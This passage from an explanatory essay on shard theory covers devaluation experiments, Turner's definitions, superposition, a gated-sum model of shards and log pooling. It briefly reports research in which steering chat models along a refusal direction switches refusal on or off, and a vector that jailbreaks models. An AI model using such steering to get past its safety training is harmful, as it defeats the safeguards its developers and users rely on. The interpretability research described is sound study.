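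In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that practice could change the result. Rats that had made only 100 rewarded presses cut back when the food was spoiled, but after 500 rewarded presses, rats pressed about as much as those whose food was still good. Psychologists call behavior a habit if it persists after its reward is devalued, and goal-directed if it does not. Practice does not reliably produce habits, however. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits in people through repetition.

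In Adams's experiment, the same reward for the same movement first produced behavior that responded to the value of the outcome, and later behavior that did not. So we couldn't tell which of the two an animal has from its history of reinforcement alone, which is what the 2022 definition of a shard relies on. The order is also the reverse of the one in Pope and Turner's story of the baby, where a reflex comes first and planning grows out of it. Both orders may occur, since learning to plan at all is different from planning a particular task and then no longer needing the plan.

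### What the baby would do

Suppose the baby is now a toddler. At her grandmother's house she drinks juice from a cup and is violently sick, and from then on she can't stand juice. The next day, she sees a sealed juice pouch on the kitchen table at home. Her behavior before she takes another sip is what matters.

If she has only the grabbing reflex, she reaches for the pouch. The reflex responds only to the sight of a pouch, regardless of what is inside or what drinking it would do to her. It will weaken only after she has drunk and been disgusted, probably several times.

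A juice habit would be a longer routine, in which every day after her nap she walks to the kitchen, opens a low cupboard and brings a pouch to her father. She would do this today as well, and might look purposeful until the straw reached her mouth. Devaluation cannot distinguish this habit from the reflex, because both depend on present cues and both persist until reinforcement changes them. Varying the cues could tell them apart, for example by leaving a pouch on the floor halfway to the kitchen. With the reflex she would stop and grab it, while with the habit she might walk past it to the cupboard.

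A toddler with a planning juice-shard might reach for the pouch even when her world model predicts that the juice will make her sick. Pope and Turner say that the juice-shard favors plans that lead to juice, and this plan still does. Suppose the shard raises the score of reaching by 2, and another shard, built up by earlier illnesses, lowers it by 3 once the model predicts sickness. The total is then −1, so she is less likely to reach than if neither shard were active, although the juice-shard's contribution hasn't changed. If the other shard lowered the score by only 1, she would probably still reach for the pouch, knowing that the juice would make her sick. The test would then classify her as acting from habit, although she had planned the action.

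So devaluation tests whether the whole agent responds to a change in the outcome, not what any one shard is doing. A better test for shard theory may be to keep the juice as good as it was but break the connection between the action and the juice. The toddler's father could empty the pouch into the sink while she watches, then put it back on the table. A shard that favors plans leading to juice should immediately stop favoring reaching for the pouch, with no help from other shards, while a reflex would still send her arm toward it. This assumes that she understands what she saw and that she wants the juice rather than the pouch, which a toddler may well like as a toy.

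Even a clean result would fit several explanations. A toddler with the same utility function in all contexts would also ignore an empty pouch, so passing the test does not show that she has shards. She could also fail it despite having a planner. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats that had fallen ill after working for a food kept working for it at the usual rate unless they had a chance to taste it again first. Those rats may have predicted the outcome correctly but relied on an outdated memory of how good it was. And a toddler who refuses the pouch after being sick may just feel ill at the picture of fruit on the front, without predicting anything.

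The test also classifies whichever computation controlled the behavior on that occasion. Under the 2022 definition, the grabbing reflex, the routine and the planning rule all belong to one juice-shard. The same child could ignore the empty pouch when she is paying attention and grab it when she is tired. There is then no single answer to whether her juice-shard is a reflex or a goal-seeker, although the question makes sense for each of its subshards.

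## Turner's 2024 definition: motivational circuits that switch on independently

On 1 May 2024, Turner posted a new candidate definition on LessWrong. He proposed that a policy has shards if it implements at least two "motivational circuits" that can activate independently of each other. He also gave a more exact version, in which the contexts that activate the circuits are "compositionally represented".

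Turner's 2024 definition no longer refers to the history of reinforcement, so a copy of a trained maze network has the same shards as the original even if someone typed in its weights by hand. Turner noted that whether a policy has shards now depends on how it works internally, so two networks could behave identically even though only one has shards.

### Wanting food and missing one's parents

Turner's example is a person who wants food and also wants to see their parents again, with both wants affecting their plans. Suppose the person's brain is in state $h$ when neither want is active, that wanting food adds a vector $f$ to this state, and that missing the parents adds a vector $p$. There are then four possible states:

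| | Not missing parents | Missing parents |
|---|---|---|
| **Not wanting food** | $h$: goes on reading | $h + p$: phones home |
| **Wanting food** | $h + f$: makes a sandwich | $h + f + p$: visits the parents for dinner |

"Compositionally represented" most naturally means that the last state is the sum of its parts. Hunger makes the same change whether or not the person misses their parents, so anyone who had measured three of the states could predict the fourth. A network could instead produce these four behaviors from four unrelated patterns, like a phrasebook with a separate entry for each sentence. That network would have no shards, because nothing in it would represent hunger separately.

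The wants can still be correlated. The smell of a family recipe might set off both, and the definition only requires that all four on/off combinations be possible. The behavior when both are on also doesn't have to be the sum of what each want produces alone. For example, neither want would have led to a plan for dinner with the parents by itself.

Turner says that humans have shards. He says the maze network does too, because researchers found one activation direction for the cheese and another for the top-right corner. He excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It always maximizes one utility function, so in Turner's view it has no two motives that could switch on and off separately. For the same reason, he excludes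 a trained network that plans toward a single goal. The AIXI case is disputable, because a utility function can have one term for food and another for parents.

### The link to steering vectors

Turner sees a surprisingly deep link between policies made of shards and AIs that people can control with steering vectors. In the table's example, if hunger always adds $f$, a researcher who knows $f$ can add it by hand to make the system hungry without affecting the other want. No single vector would do this if the four states were unrelated patterns.

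It is harder to argue from steering to shards than from shards to steering, because successful steering does not show which directions are motivational. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a language model that has read the words "The keys on the table". A vector that makes "are" more probable relative to "is" steers the model toward the plural, but nobody would say that the model is motivated by plurals. Levine also describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several chat models, one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. Refusal is much closer to a motive than grammatical number is, yet steering works the same way for both.

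### What makes a circuit motivational?

Turner admitted that he had not defined "motivational circuit", and that the obvious definitions seem to include every neural network whose outputs vary. For example, suppose a motivational circuit is any part of a network whose activity changes the probabilities of actions. A single-layer network that computes action logits from the pixels of a 64-by-64 picture would then have 4,096 shards, because each pixel can be bright or dark regardless of the others and each slightly changes those probabilities.

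Narrower definitions tend to exclude things that shard theorists want to count as shards. Requiring the circuit to favor actions because of their predicted results excludes the pixels, but also the baby's grabbing reflex. The maze network would count only if it turned out to predict where its moves lead. A compromise would require the circuit to push toward the same outcome from many starting points, as a thermostat does. This excludes a single pixel and includes cheese-seeking, but the definition would have to specify how many starting points are enough.

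*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* treats circuits as directions in a network's parameters. This might give "circuit" an exact meaning, but it does not help define "motivational". Turner also lets an observer count a liking for ice cream and a liking for cookies as either one shard or two, which is awkward because the definition requires at least two.

### How many shards fit in a layer

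The other fault Turner named is geometric. He reasoned that if contexts are strictly compositional, their directions must all be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal directions, so a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, could have no more shards than its layers have dimensions. He thought this was obviously wrong.

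To see why angles matter, suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents wanting food as (1, 0) and missing one's parents as (0, 1). A later circuit can check for either want by taking a dot product, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a person has both wants, the layer is at (1, 1) and each check correctly gives 1. Now suppose the layer also represents wanting sleep as (0.6, 0.8). When only this want is active, the check for food gives 0.6 and the check for missing parents gives 0.8, so a person who was only tired would also act somewhat hungry and very homesick.

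Turner's limit of $d$ holds even if the directions that store wants aren't at right angles, though his argument assumes they are. A circuit can check for a want with a different vector from the one that stores it, and this can separate any set of directions in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Such a set still has at most $d$ members. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a linear readout cannot perfectly recover more independently varying features than the layer has dimensions. The limit is lower in practice because the same dimensions have to hold everything else the network represents.

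Networks may get around this through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues proposed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They noted that only $n$ directions can be orthogonal in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with $n$. Because of the overlap, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

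A reply to Turner suggested repairing the definition in this way. Instead of no overlap, it would require only that the overlap between any two directions stay below some small number $\varepsilon$, or that the directions have what mathematicians call the restricted isometry property. Let $x$ be the list of how strongly each want is active, and let the matrix $\Phi$ turn that list into the layer's activations. The property is that

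$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\|^2 \;\le\; \|\Phi x\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|x\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every $x$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. In words, a small group of active wants produces an activation vector about as long as it would be if each want had its own dimension. Two different groups of up to $k/2$ wants can then never produce the same activations. The difference between their lists has at most $k$ nonzero entries, so $\Phi$ cannot shrink it to zero.

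More directions fit in a space if they are allowed to overlap a little. In four dimensions, at most four directions can be mutually orthogonal, such as the four axes. The eight directions of the form (½, ±½, ±½, ±½) also have length 1. The overlap between any of them and an axis is ½ in size, and the overlap between any two of them is 0 or ½ in size. Allowing overlaps of up to ½ therefore raises the number of directions from 4 to 12.

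An overlap of 0.5 is too much to be useful, but larger spaces can fit many directions with much smaller overlaps. A layer of 4,096 dimensions has room for at least about $e^{4096\,\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with overlaps of up to $\varepsilon$, according to a standard estimate based on random directions. This gives about 28,000 directions for overlaps of up to 0.1, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ for overlaps of up to 0.2.

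Far fewer wants can be active together. Suppose each want is either off or on at strength 1, and no overlap exceeds 0.1. With five wants on, the check for any of them gives at least 0.6, because the other four can subtract at most 0.1 each. The check for a want that is off gives at most 0.5, so a circuit with a threshold of 0.55 always responds correctly. With six wants on, the check can give as little as 0.5 for a want that is on and as much as 0.6 for one that is off, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. This restriction fits shard theory quite well, since each shard is already supposed to be active only in certain contexts.

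The restricted isometry property is a better requirement than spreading the directions out, because it covers combinations of wants as well as pairs of directions. Shi and colleagues give an example where spacing is not enough: three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are as far apart as three directions can be, but they add up to zero, so a layer in which all three wants are active looks exactly like one in which none is.

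The repair requires choosing $\delta$ and $k$, and neither has an obvious value. Levine points out that the mathematics behind the property assumes the directions are known, but a trained network does not come with a list of them.

Another problem is that the repair counts the contexts a layer can store, while a shard is a circuit that does something in response to its context. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit that separates storage from computation for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of outputs that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of the width. The result applies to networks that must be able to handle every task in the family, so we can't use it to calculate how many shards a particular network can have. But it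 suggests that the number of weights may limit the number of shards long before the number of directions does.

### Steering as a test of independence

If Turner's link holds, adding the vector for one motive should produce that motive's effect across many situations, and adding the vectors for two motives should produce both effects. The vector for a trait is usually the average difference in activations between examples that show it and examples that don't.

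Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested single steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behavior and personality. The vectors worked on average, but their effect varied in size from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviors. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behavior. If so, those behaviors are not compositionally represented in the sense of the table.

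Another possibility is that the right direction exists but researchers have measured it badly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that a simple signal-to-noise ratio predicted how well steering worked across six models and 38 datasets, with a correlation of 0.76. They then built artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was unrelated to the largest overlap between features (−0.01). This is mildly encouraging for the near-orthogonal repair, since it gives no sign that small overlaps spoil steering. But the artificial data was built to have a true direction, so the experiment cannot show that real behaviors have one, and Braun may still be right about many of them.

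Adding several vectors at once is a more direct test of independence. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences and applied up to four at a time to two language models. The traits came through much more weakly as the number of vectors grew, with each of the several methods they tried for combining vectors.

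Large overlaps may be part of the reason. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the overlaps between vectors for five conversational tones in a small language model. The overlap was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors, both far larger in magnitude than the 0.1 in the example above. If the concise and expert vectors are each scaled to length 1 and added together, a check for either tone gives 0.55 instead of 1. For the casual and empathetic pair, it gives 1.46. The overlaps might partly come from the training examples, though, since expert answers are often long.

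*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports more success with vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety training). Simply adding the vectors worked reliably when each had the right layer and strength, and vectors that were closer to orthogonal combined better. We would expect this from the repaired definition. The overall evidence is still mixed. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites one finding that several vectors added at the same layer can interfere destructively, and another that vectors added at separate layers do better.

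Independence therefore seems to be a matter of degree and to vary from one pair of directions to another. Turner's definition requires only that a policy have at least two independent circuits, so a network could meet it with one independent pair even if all its other circuits interfered with one another. Most of the traits in these experiments are also matters of style, such as writing in capitals or in a formal tone, so a failure to combine them is weak evidence about motives.

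### The state of the formal theory in 2026

Turner and Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, run a research group called Team Shard within MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Turner's list of the group's achievements starts with steering vectors and includes no formal version of shard theory. MATS's *Team Shard*, a notice recruiting for the winter 2027 program, credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors. It may well have helped, but that wouldn't show that the theory is true, since a false theory can also inspire a useful method.

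More than two years after Turner posted his definition, his group's notice also shows that it is still looking for theory-minded applicants to help put shard theory "on firmer mathematical footing". The group refers them to an online comment for initial thoughts.

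## Writing shards as gated terms in a choice rule

The simplest way to put numbers on Pope and Turner's metaphor of bidding is to treat a bid as an amount added to an action's logit. Let $b_i(a)$ be shard $i$'s bid for action $a$. Let $g_i(s)$ be its gate, a number that depends on the context $s$ and sets how strongly the bids count. The logit of action $a$ is then

$$z_a(s) = \sum_i g_i(s)\, b_i(a)$$

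and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as in the maze network. Pope and Turner never wrote this formula. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out a good deal of what they describe, but it is exact enough to calculate with.

The gated sum is also close to a standard kind of policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a 2025 textbook, describes policies that compute a preference for each action as a weighted sum of features of the state and the action, then apply a softmax to the preferences. The gated sum is a policy of this kind if each gate is a weighted sum of features of the context.

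### Juice, a friend, or both

Suppose a toddler can drink her juice, go to her friend, or carry the juice to her friend. In that order, her juice-shard's bids are $J = (2, -2, 1)$ and her friend-shard's bids are $F = (-2, 2, 1)$. Each shard favors its own object most, opposes the other's, and gives some support to carrying the juice over. The probabilities (rounded) are:

| | Drink juice | Go to friend | Carry juice to friend |
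|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the juice-shard active** | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| **Both fully active, bids added** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| **One shard drawn at random to decide** | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When both shards are fully active, the logits are (0, 0, 2). The bids for and against juice cancel, as do those for and against the friend, while carrying gets support from both shards. Neither shard has carrying as its first choice, but the toddler picks it about four times in five.

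The last row is a mixture, in which a coin toss decides which shard alone controls the toddler. Each action's probability is the average of its probabilities under the two shards, so carrying can't be more likely than it is under the shard that favors it most. Both shards give carrying a probability of 0.27, so the mixture does too.

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Geoffrey Hinton named models built this way products of experts. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) uses sentences as an example. One expert could check that the tenses agree, another that the verb agrees with its subject, and a third that the adjectives are in the right order. Each would accept many bad sentences, but their product would accept only sentences that satisfy all three. A mixture would use only one of the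 three, and Hinton notes that a mixture can't be sharper than the models in it.

A product also lets one shard veto an action. Suppose an angry person can shout or stay quiet. Their anger-shard alone would make shouting 50% likely, and their kindness-shard alone would make it 0.1% likely. If each shard alone determines the choice half the time, the person shouts about 25% of the time. If both are fully active and their bids add, the person shouts about 0.1% of the time.

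Sums of bids do not always produce more sensible behavior than mixtures, though. If the toddler can't carry the juice, only two actions remain, and with both shards fully active their bids cancel. She then chooses each action half the time, exactly as in the mixture. If she chooses again every second, she will turn back and forth between the juice and her friend. To stop this, something besides the sum must favor whatever she has already started, such as a gate that opens wider as the juice gets closer.

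The product has worked well for controlling simulated bodies. In *MCP*, Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019) multiplied simple movement policies together, each raised to a power that depended on the situation, which is the gated sum in another notation. Their simulated T-Rex scored 0.78 at dribbling a ball with the product and 0.07 with a mixture.

### How reward moves the gates

The training rule from the maze network, $\Delta w = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_w \log P(a)$, also applies to gates. The log-probability of the chosen action is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

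$$\log P(a) = z_a - \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Raising gate $g_i$ slightly raises the first term at a rate of $b_i(a)$. It raises the second at a rate equal to the shard's average bid, weighted by how likely each action is. So

$$\frac{\partial \log P(a)}{\partial g_i} = b_i(a) - \sum_c P(c)\, b_i(c)$$

The push on a gate is the shard's bid for the action taken minus its average bid under the current policy. The gate changes by this push times the return and the step size. Hinton's rule for training products of experts has the same form: a term computed on the observed data minus its average under the combined model.

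Suppose only the juice-shard is active, and the toddler drinks the juice and gets a reward. The juice-shard's average bid is $0.721 \times 2 - 0.013 \times 2 + 0.265 \times 1$, or about 1.68. Its bid for drinking was 2, so its gate gets a push of +0.32. The friend-shard's average bid is about −1.15 and its bid for drinking was −2, so its gate gets a push of −0.85.

The friend-shard's gate was already at zero. If it went negative, the shard's bids would reverse, and seeing her friend would make the toddler want juice. Forbidding negative gates is more natural, and it keeps the friend-shard off in this context. The juice-shard's gains shrink as it gets stronger. With the friend-shard off, the push is 1.67 when the juice-shard's gate is at 0, 0.32 when it is at 1, and 0.12 when it is at 2, because by then the toddler already drinks the juice nearly every time.

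To see what happens in other contexts, suppose each gate is a weighted sum of context features, $g_i(s) = \sum_k \theta_{ik}\, x_k(s)$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$. A reward in context $s$ then changes the gate in another context $s'$ by

$$\Delta g_i(s') = \alpha\, G\, \big(x(s) \cdot x(s')\big)\Big(b_i(a) - \sum_c P(c)\, b_i(c)\Big)$$

where the dot product measures how much the two contexts have in common. Say the toddler drank the juice in the kitchen, after her nap, with a pouch in sight, and each of these is a feature that is either on or off. Seeing a pouch in the park in the morning shares one feature of the three, so the juice-shard's gate rises there by a third as much as in the kitchen. In a context with none of the three features it doesn't change.

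This gives one way to derive Pope and Turner's claim that shards are strongest in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. The claim depends heavily on which situations count as alike. If the network's only feature were "awake", one reward in the kitchen would strengthen the juice-shard everywhere. The sunflower dispute had the same difficulty, which a formula can't resolve without a list of the features that a brain or network actually uses.

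The rule differs from Pope and Turner's 2022 account in one respect. They say that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but under this rule reward can weaken them. Suppose that, with only the juice-shard active, the toddler happens to carry the juice to her friend and gets a reward. The push on the juice-shard's gate is $1 - 1.68 = -0.68$, and the push on the friend-shard's gate is $1 + 1.15 = 2.15$. The juice-shard therefore gets weaker, while the friend-shard, which played no part in the decision, gets much stronger.

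Their account fits better if training changes the bids instead of the gates. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), when an action $a$ turns out better than expected, its logit rises in proportion to $1 - P(a)$, and every other action's logit falls in proportion to its own probability. In the gated sum, each shard's bids change by this amount multiplied by the shard's gate. After the rewarded carrying, the juice-shard's bid for carrying therefore gets a push of 0.73 and its bid for drinking a push of −0.72, while the friend-shard's bids don't change.

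In a real network both kinds of change would happen at once. What a shard learns would also depend on how the network computes its gate. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative and pass back no gradient while they do. A shard with this kind of gate would learn nothing while off, as Pope and Turner's account requires. But a reward received in a new context also couldn't train the gate to open there unless something else opened it first.

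Averaged over many tries in the same context, the push on a gate is the covariance between the return and the shard's bids. A shard gains strength where the actions it favors have higher returns than the alternatives. If all actions have the same return, the average push is zero. Suppose drinking and visiting each have a return of 1, while carrying the juice over has a return of 2. If only the juice-shard is active at the start, the average push is −0.18 on the juice-shard and +0.57 on the friend-shard. The friend-shard gains strength because opening its gate is the quickest way to make carrying more likely.

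### What fixed bids leave out

The bids in this model are a fixed table, so the toddler does no planning. If her father empties the pouch while she watches, the juice-shard still bids 2 for drinking from it. Its gate could learn to close at the sight of an empty pouch, but only after she had tried to drink from one a few times. A shard that queries a world model would have to recompute its bids each time. It might score each possible outcome, then bid for an action according to the average score of the outcomes it predicts. The softmax and the rule for gates could stay the same, but most of the intelligence would then be in the predictions.

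The formula also models the choice of only one action at a time from a short list. The toddler's real options include plans with many steps, and something has to bring those plans to mind. One could treat thoughts as actions that shards bid for, but then the list of options would be enormous, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain narrows it down.

Garrett Baker (2022), in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, proposed a model that covers some of this. He complained that shard theory had no way of attaching numbers to its concepts, which made it hard to prove any given shard explanation wrong. His example has two shards. Fatman likes doughnuts, Littleboy likes being thin, and each spends its bids on actions that it expects to bring about what it likes. How many bids it has depends on the context:

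| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| **Doughnut in the room** | 10 | 1 |
| **Doughnut in the next room** | 5 | 1 |
| **Mirror in the room** | 1 | 10 |
| **Unremarkable room** | 1 | 1 |

These numbers act as gates. If there is a doughnut in the room and another next door, adding Fatman's entries gives 15 bids and multiplying them gives 50. Littleboy gets 2 bids by adding and 1 by multiplying. Fatman's advantage is therefore 7.5 to 1 with addition and 50 to 1 with multiplication, and Baker did not know which rule was right. He suspected that neither works for closely related contexts, since a second doughnut in the same room should probably add less than the first.

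Learning would consist of changes to this table, and perhaps also to the rule for combining contexts. Baker suggested studying it in a simple grid of rooms, with a reward of +1 for eating a doughnut, −10 a few steps after eating it, and +0.5 for passing up a room that contains one. He did not specify whether shards can see each other's plans or commit themselves in advance, leaving that to experiment. So the model is meant to be game-theoretic, but while it has players and budgets, it has no rules for how the players respond to one another.

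### Pooling agents inside a network

Richard Ngo, who had criticized shard theorists for neglecting how rational agents arise, later co-wrote a more mathematical treatment of a similar question. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives high probability to petting one. The paper defines the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability, because networks like language models are trained to maximize log-probability.

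Several agents $P_1, \dots, P_n$ combine into one by logarithmic pooling:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}, \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = 1$$

The number $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log pool is again a product of experts, equivalent to a weighted average of the agents' logits. Its weights must sum to 1, but the gates in the gated sum need not. If the toddler's two shards each have a weight of ½ instead of 1, the logits are (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 2), and she carries the juice over 58% of the time instead of 79%. A log pool can't represent the difference between two strong desires and two weak ones without changing the agents themselves.

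Lee and colleagues ask when every agent benefits from joining a pool, in the sense that its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. With two outcomes, they prove, this is impossible for two agents that disagree. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to the first outcome, and let $x$ be the pooled probability. The agent's gain works out as

$$(x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

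so it gains only if the pool leans further than it does toward the outcome it already favors. But $x$ always lies between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_1$ is the smaller, agent 1 gains only if $x_1$ is above ½, and agent 2 gains only if $x_2$ is below ½, which can't both be true.

With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain. Suppose one agent gives milk 70%, juice 29.9% and water 0.1%, while another gives milk 70%, juice 0.1% and water 29.9%. An equal log pool gives milk about 95%, because each agent nearly vetoes the other's second choice. Each agent's average log-probability rises from −0.62 to −0.53. A mixture would leave milk at 70%. Lee and colleagues prove that mixtures never make some agents better off without making others worse off, and compare mixing to letting a randomly chosen dictator decide.

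The juice-shard and the friend-shard fail this test even though they reach a compromise. The juice-shard's average bid is 1.68 when it has sole control and 0.58 in the equal pool, and the friend-shard's falls by the same amount. This seems to me a limitation of the measure as an account of cooperation, because it compares the pool with each shard having complete control. Two shards in one brain can't both have complete control, and the realistic alternative to pooling may be dithering.

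Other theorems concern agents made of smaller agents. A parent agent can gain from joining a pool while one of its subagents loses, and some collections of agents have no set of weights that benefits them all. Lee and colleagues also show that if a developer increases the weight of a friendly persona in a language model while keeping the model's overall behavior almost unchanged, some opposed persona must gain weight too. This is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because something has to offset the added weight if the total barely changes. The theorem doesn't show that either persona exists as a separate mechanism, and the paper says explicitly that its components need not correspond to circuits in a trained model.

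### The same policy from different shards

Suppose a researcher knows the toddler's probabilities exactly in every context. The researcher still can't work out her shards. Replace $J$ and $F$ with their sum and difference:

$$J + F = (0, 0, 2), \qquad J - F = (4, -4, 0)$$

The first favors carrying the juice over and is indifferent to the rest. The second favors drinking over visiting and is indifferent to carrying. For any gates $g_J$ and $g_F$,

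$$g_J J + g_F F = \frac{g_J + g_F}{2}\,(J + F) + \frac{g_J - g_F}{2}\,(J - F)$$

The new pair therefore gives the same logits in every context when its gates are half the sum and half the difference of the old gates. For example, with only the juice-shard active, both new gates are ½, and the logits are (2, −2, 1) as before. The old pair describes a desire for juice and a desire for company, while the new pair describes a desire to combine them and a preference between them.

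The same trick works for any number of shards, since one can mix their bids in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the gates. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a result that limits how much these descriptions can differ. It applies to softmax models whose logits are sums of products, including the gated sum and language models such as GPT-3. If two such models have the same number of terms and always give the same probabilities, their terms are linear mixtures of each other. This requires at least one more output than there are terms. The toddler has three actions and two shards, so every other two-shard description of her is a mixture of $J$ and $F$.

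Forbidding negative gates rules out the sum and difference, because $J - F$ would have a gate of −½ when only the friend-shard is active. But it still allows other alternatives, such as $J' = J - 0.1F$ and $F' = F - 0.1J$, whose gates are never negative. When only the juice-shard is active, for example, the gates are about 1.01 for $J'$ and 0.10 for $F'$.

One could also ask for as few active shards as possible in each context. If there are exactly two shards, no gate is negative, and $J$ and $F$ are each sometimes active alone, this requirement determines $J$ and $F$ except for their order and scale. (Doubling a shard's bids and halving its gate makes no difference.) But if a third shard is allowed, one could add $J + F$, and that shard alone would be enough when the toddler wants juice and company equally. The number of shards therefore depends on how one weighs having few shards in total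 against having few active in each context.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove related results for networks that learn to classify data produced by hidden variables. In one setting, the network has as many neurons as variables, its activations can't be negative, and training favors small activations. Under some further assumptions, each neuron then tracks exactly one variable. In another setting, only a few variables are active at a time, and a method like a sparse autoencoder can recover them if the network's measurements keep different combinations distinct. Both results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to find shards by looking for sparse activity. However, they assume that a true list of variables produced the data, and shard theorists also need to establish whether a network has a true list of shards.

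Without some restriction on the bids, the gated sum can describe any policy. The maze network has five actions, so five shards are enough. Each shard has a bid of 1 for one action and 0 for the others, and its gate is that action's logit minus the lowest of the five. None of these shards relates to cheese. A cheese-shard's bids would have to change from maze to maze, since the cheese may be to the left in one and to the right in another. But if bids can depend on the maze in any way, a single shard can reproduce the whole network.

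Baker faced this problem when a reader asked how anyone could test his model. He replied that a proposed set of shards for the maze network would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the network's moves. It would also fail if the function merely listed the network's move in every situation, because that would compress nothing. He also agreed that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximizers of expected utility, which would stop people from explaining every possible behavior by saying that a shard bid for it. That restriction would give the formula some content, but it would exclude the baby's grabbing reflex, as the narrower definitions of a motivational circuit do.

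## Options, skills and robot behavior modules

Shards sounded familiar to several readers of Pope and Turner's essay. One commenter compared how shards bid to an account of how a lamprey's brain selects its next movement. Another said the descriptions and even some of the vocabulary closely resembled hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which programs learn whole routines as well as single actions.

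Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, made the complaint more general. He thought that most of shard theory was at least approximately true, but that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He traced most of them to models of the mind as many agents and to active inference, the theory that brains act to make their own predictions come true. He thought the new vocabulary did some harm because it made the older research hard for people in AI safety to find. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo complained that shard theory basically restated a common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics, and was not even a hypothesis.

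Turner replied to Ngo that he had always taken that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, not heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He also said he had felt "gaslit" by people who told him they had invented the theory long ago but did not seem to understand it. Another reader compared shard theory to the view of some behavioral economists that people work out their preferences only when they have to choose, with weights that depend on context. Turner agreed that the two were related, but said shard theory could be seen as a hypothesis about where such preferences come from.

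The terms "hierarchical reinforcement learning" and "many agents" cover systems that work in quite different ways, so whether shards are a new idea depends on which system one compares them with.

### Options

An option is a routine that an agent can choose as though it were a single action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined it in 1999 by three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$, which is the probability of stopping in state $s$. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) give the example of a squirrel storing acorns in its nest. The option may start when the squirrel has acorns in its cheek pouches. The policy is to carry them and find a nest, and the option stops when the acorns are inside.

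Options are usually run by call-and-return, in which a higher-level policy selects an option and does not select another until that one stops, which may be hundreds of steps later. In the gated sum, by contrast, every shard's influence can change at every step. An option's starting condition also determines only whether the option can run, while a shard's context determines how much weight the shard gets.

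The learning rules are more alike. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, point out that options were first set up so that many could learn from the same experience, but that many recent methods update only the running option. They revive the older approach, in which an option that isn't running can learn from a movement it would also have made. Updating only the running option is closer to Pope and Turner's account of how reward changes shards, while the older approach is closer to the gate-training rule, which can strengthen a shard that was off.

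### Robots with several behaviors

McGill University (2023) lists robot behaviors among the inspirations for options. The best-known behavior-based design is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks published in 1986. Brooks built a robot's control system in layers and got each layer working before he added the next. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could replace the signals going into a lower one, or block those coming out, for a set length of time. Otherwise, the lower layer ran as before.

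The baby's tendency to turn around builds on her grabbing reflex in a similar way. Brooks decided which layers could override others, but nobody decides this for shards.

In the 1990s, Julio Rosenblatt built a navigation system for self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University in which behaviors voted. Each behavior gave every possible steering angle a vote between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplied the votes by a weight for each behavior, added them up and chose the angle with the highest total. Suppose there is a rock in the road, and two behaviors with equal weights vote as follows:

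| | Straight on | Slight left | Hard left |
|---|---|---|---|
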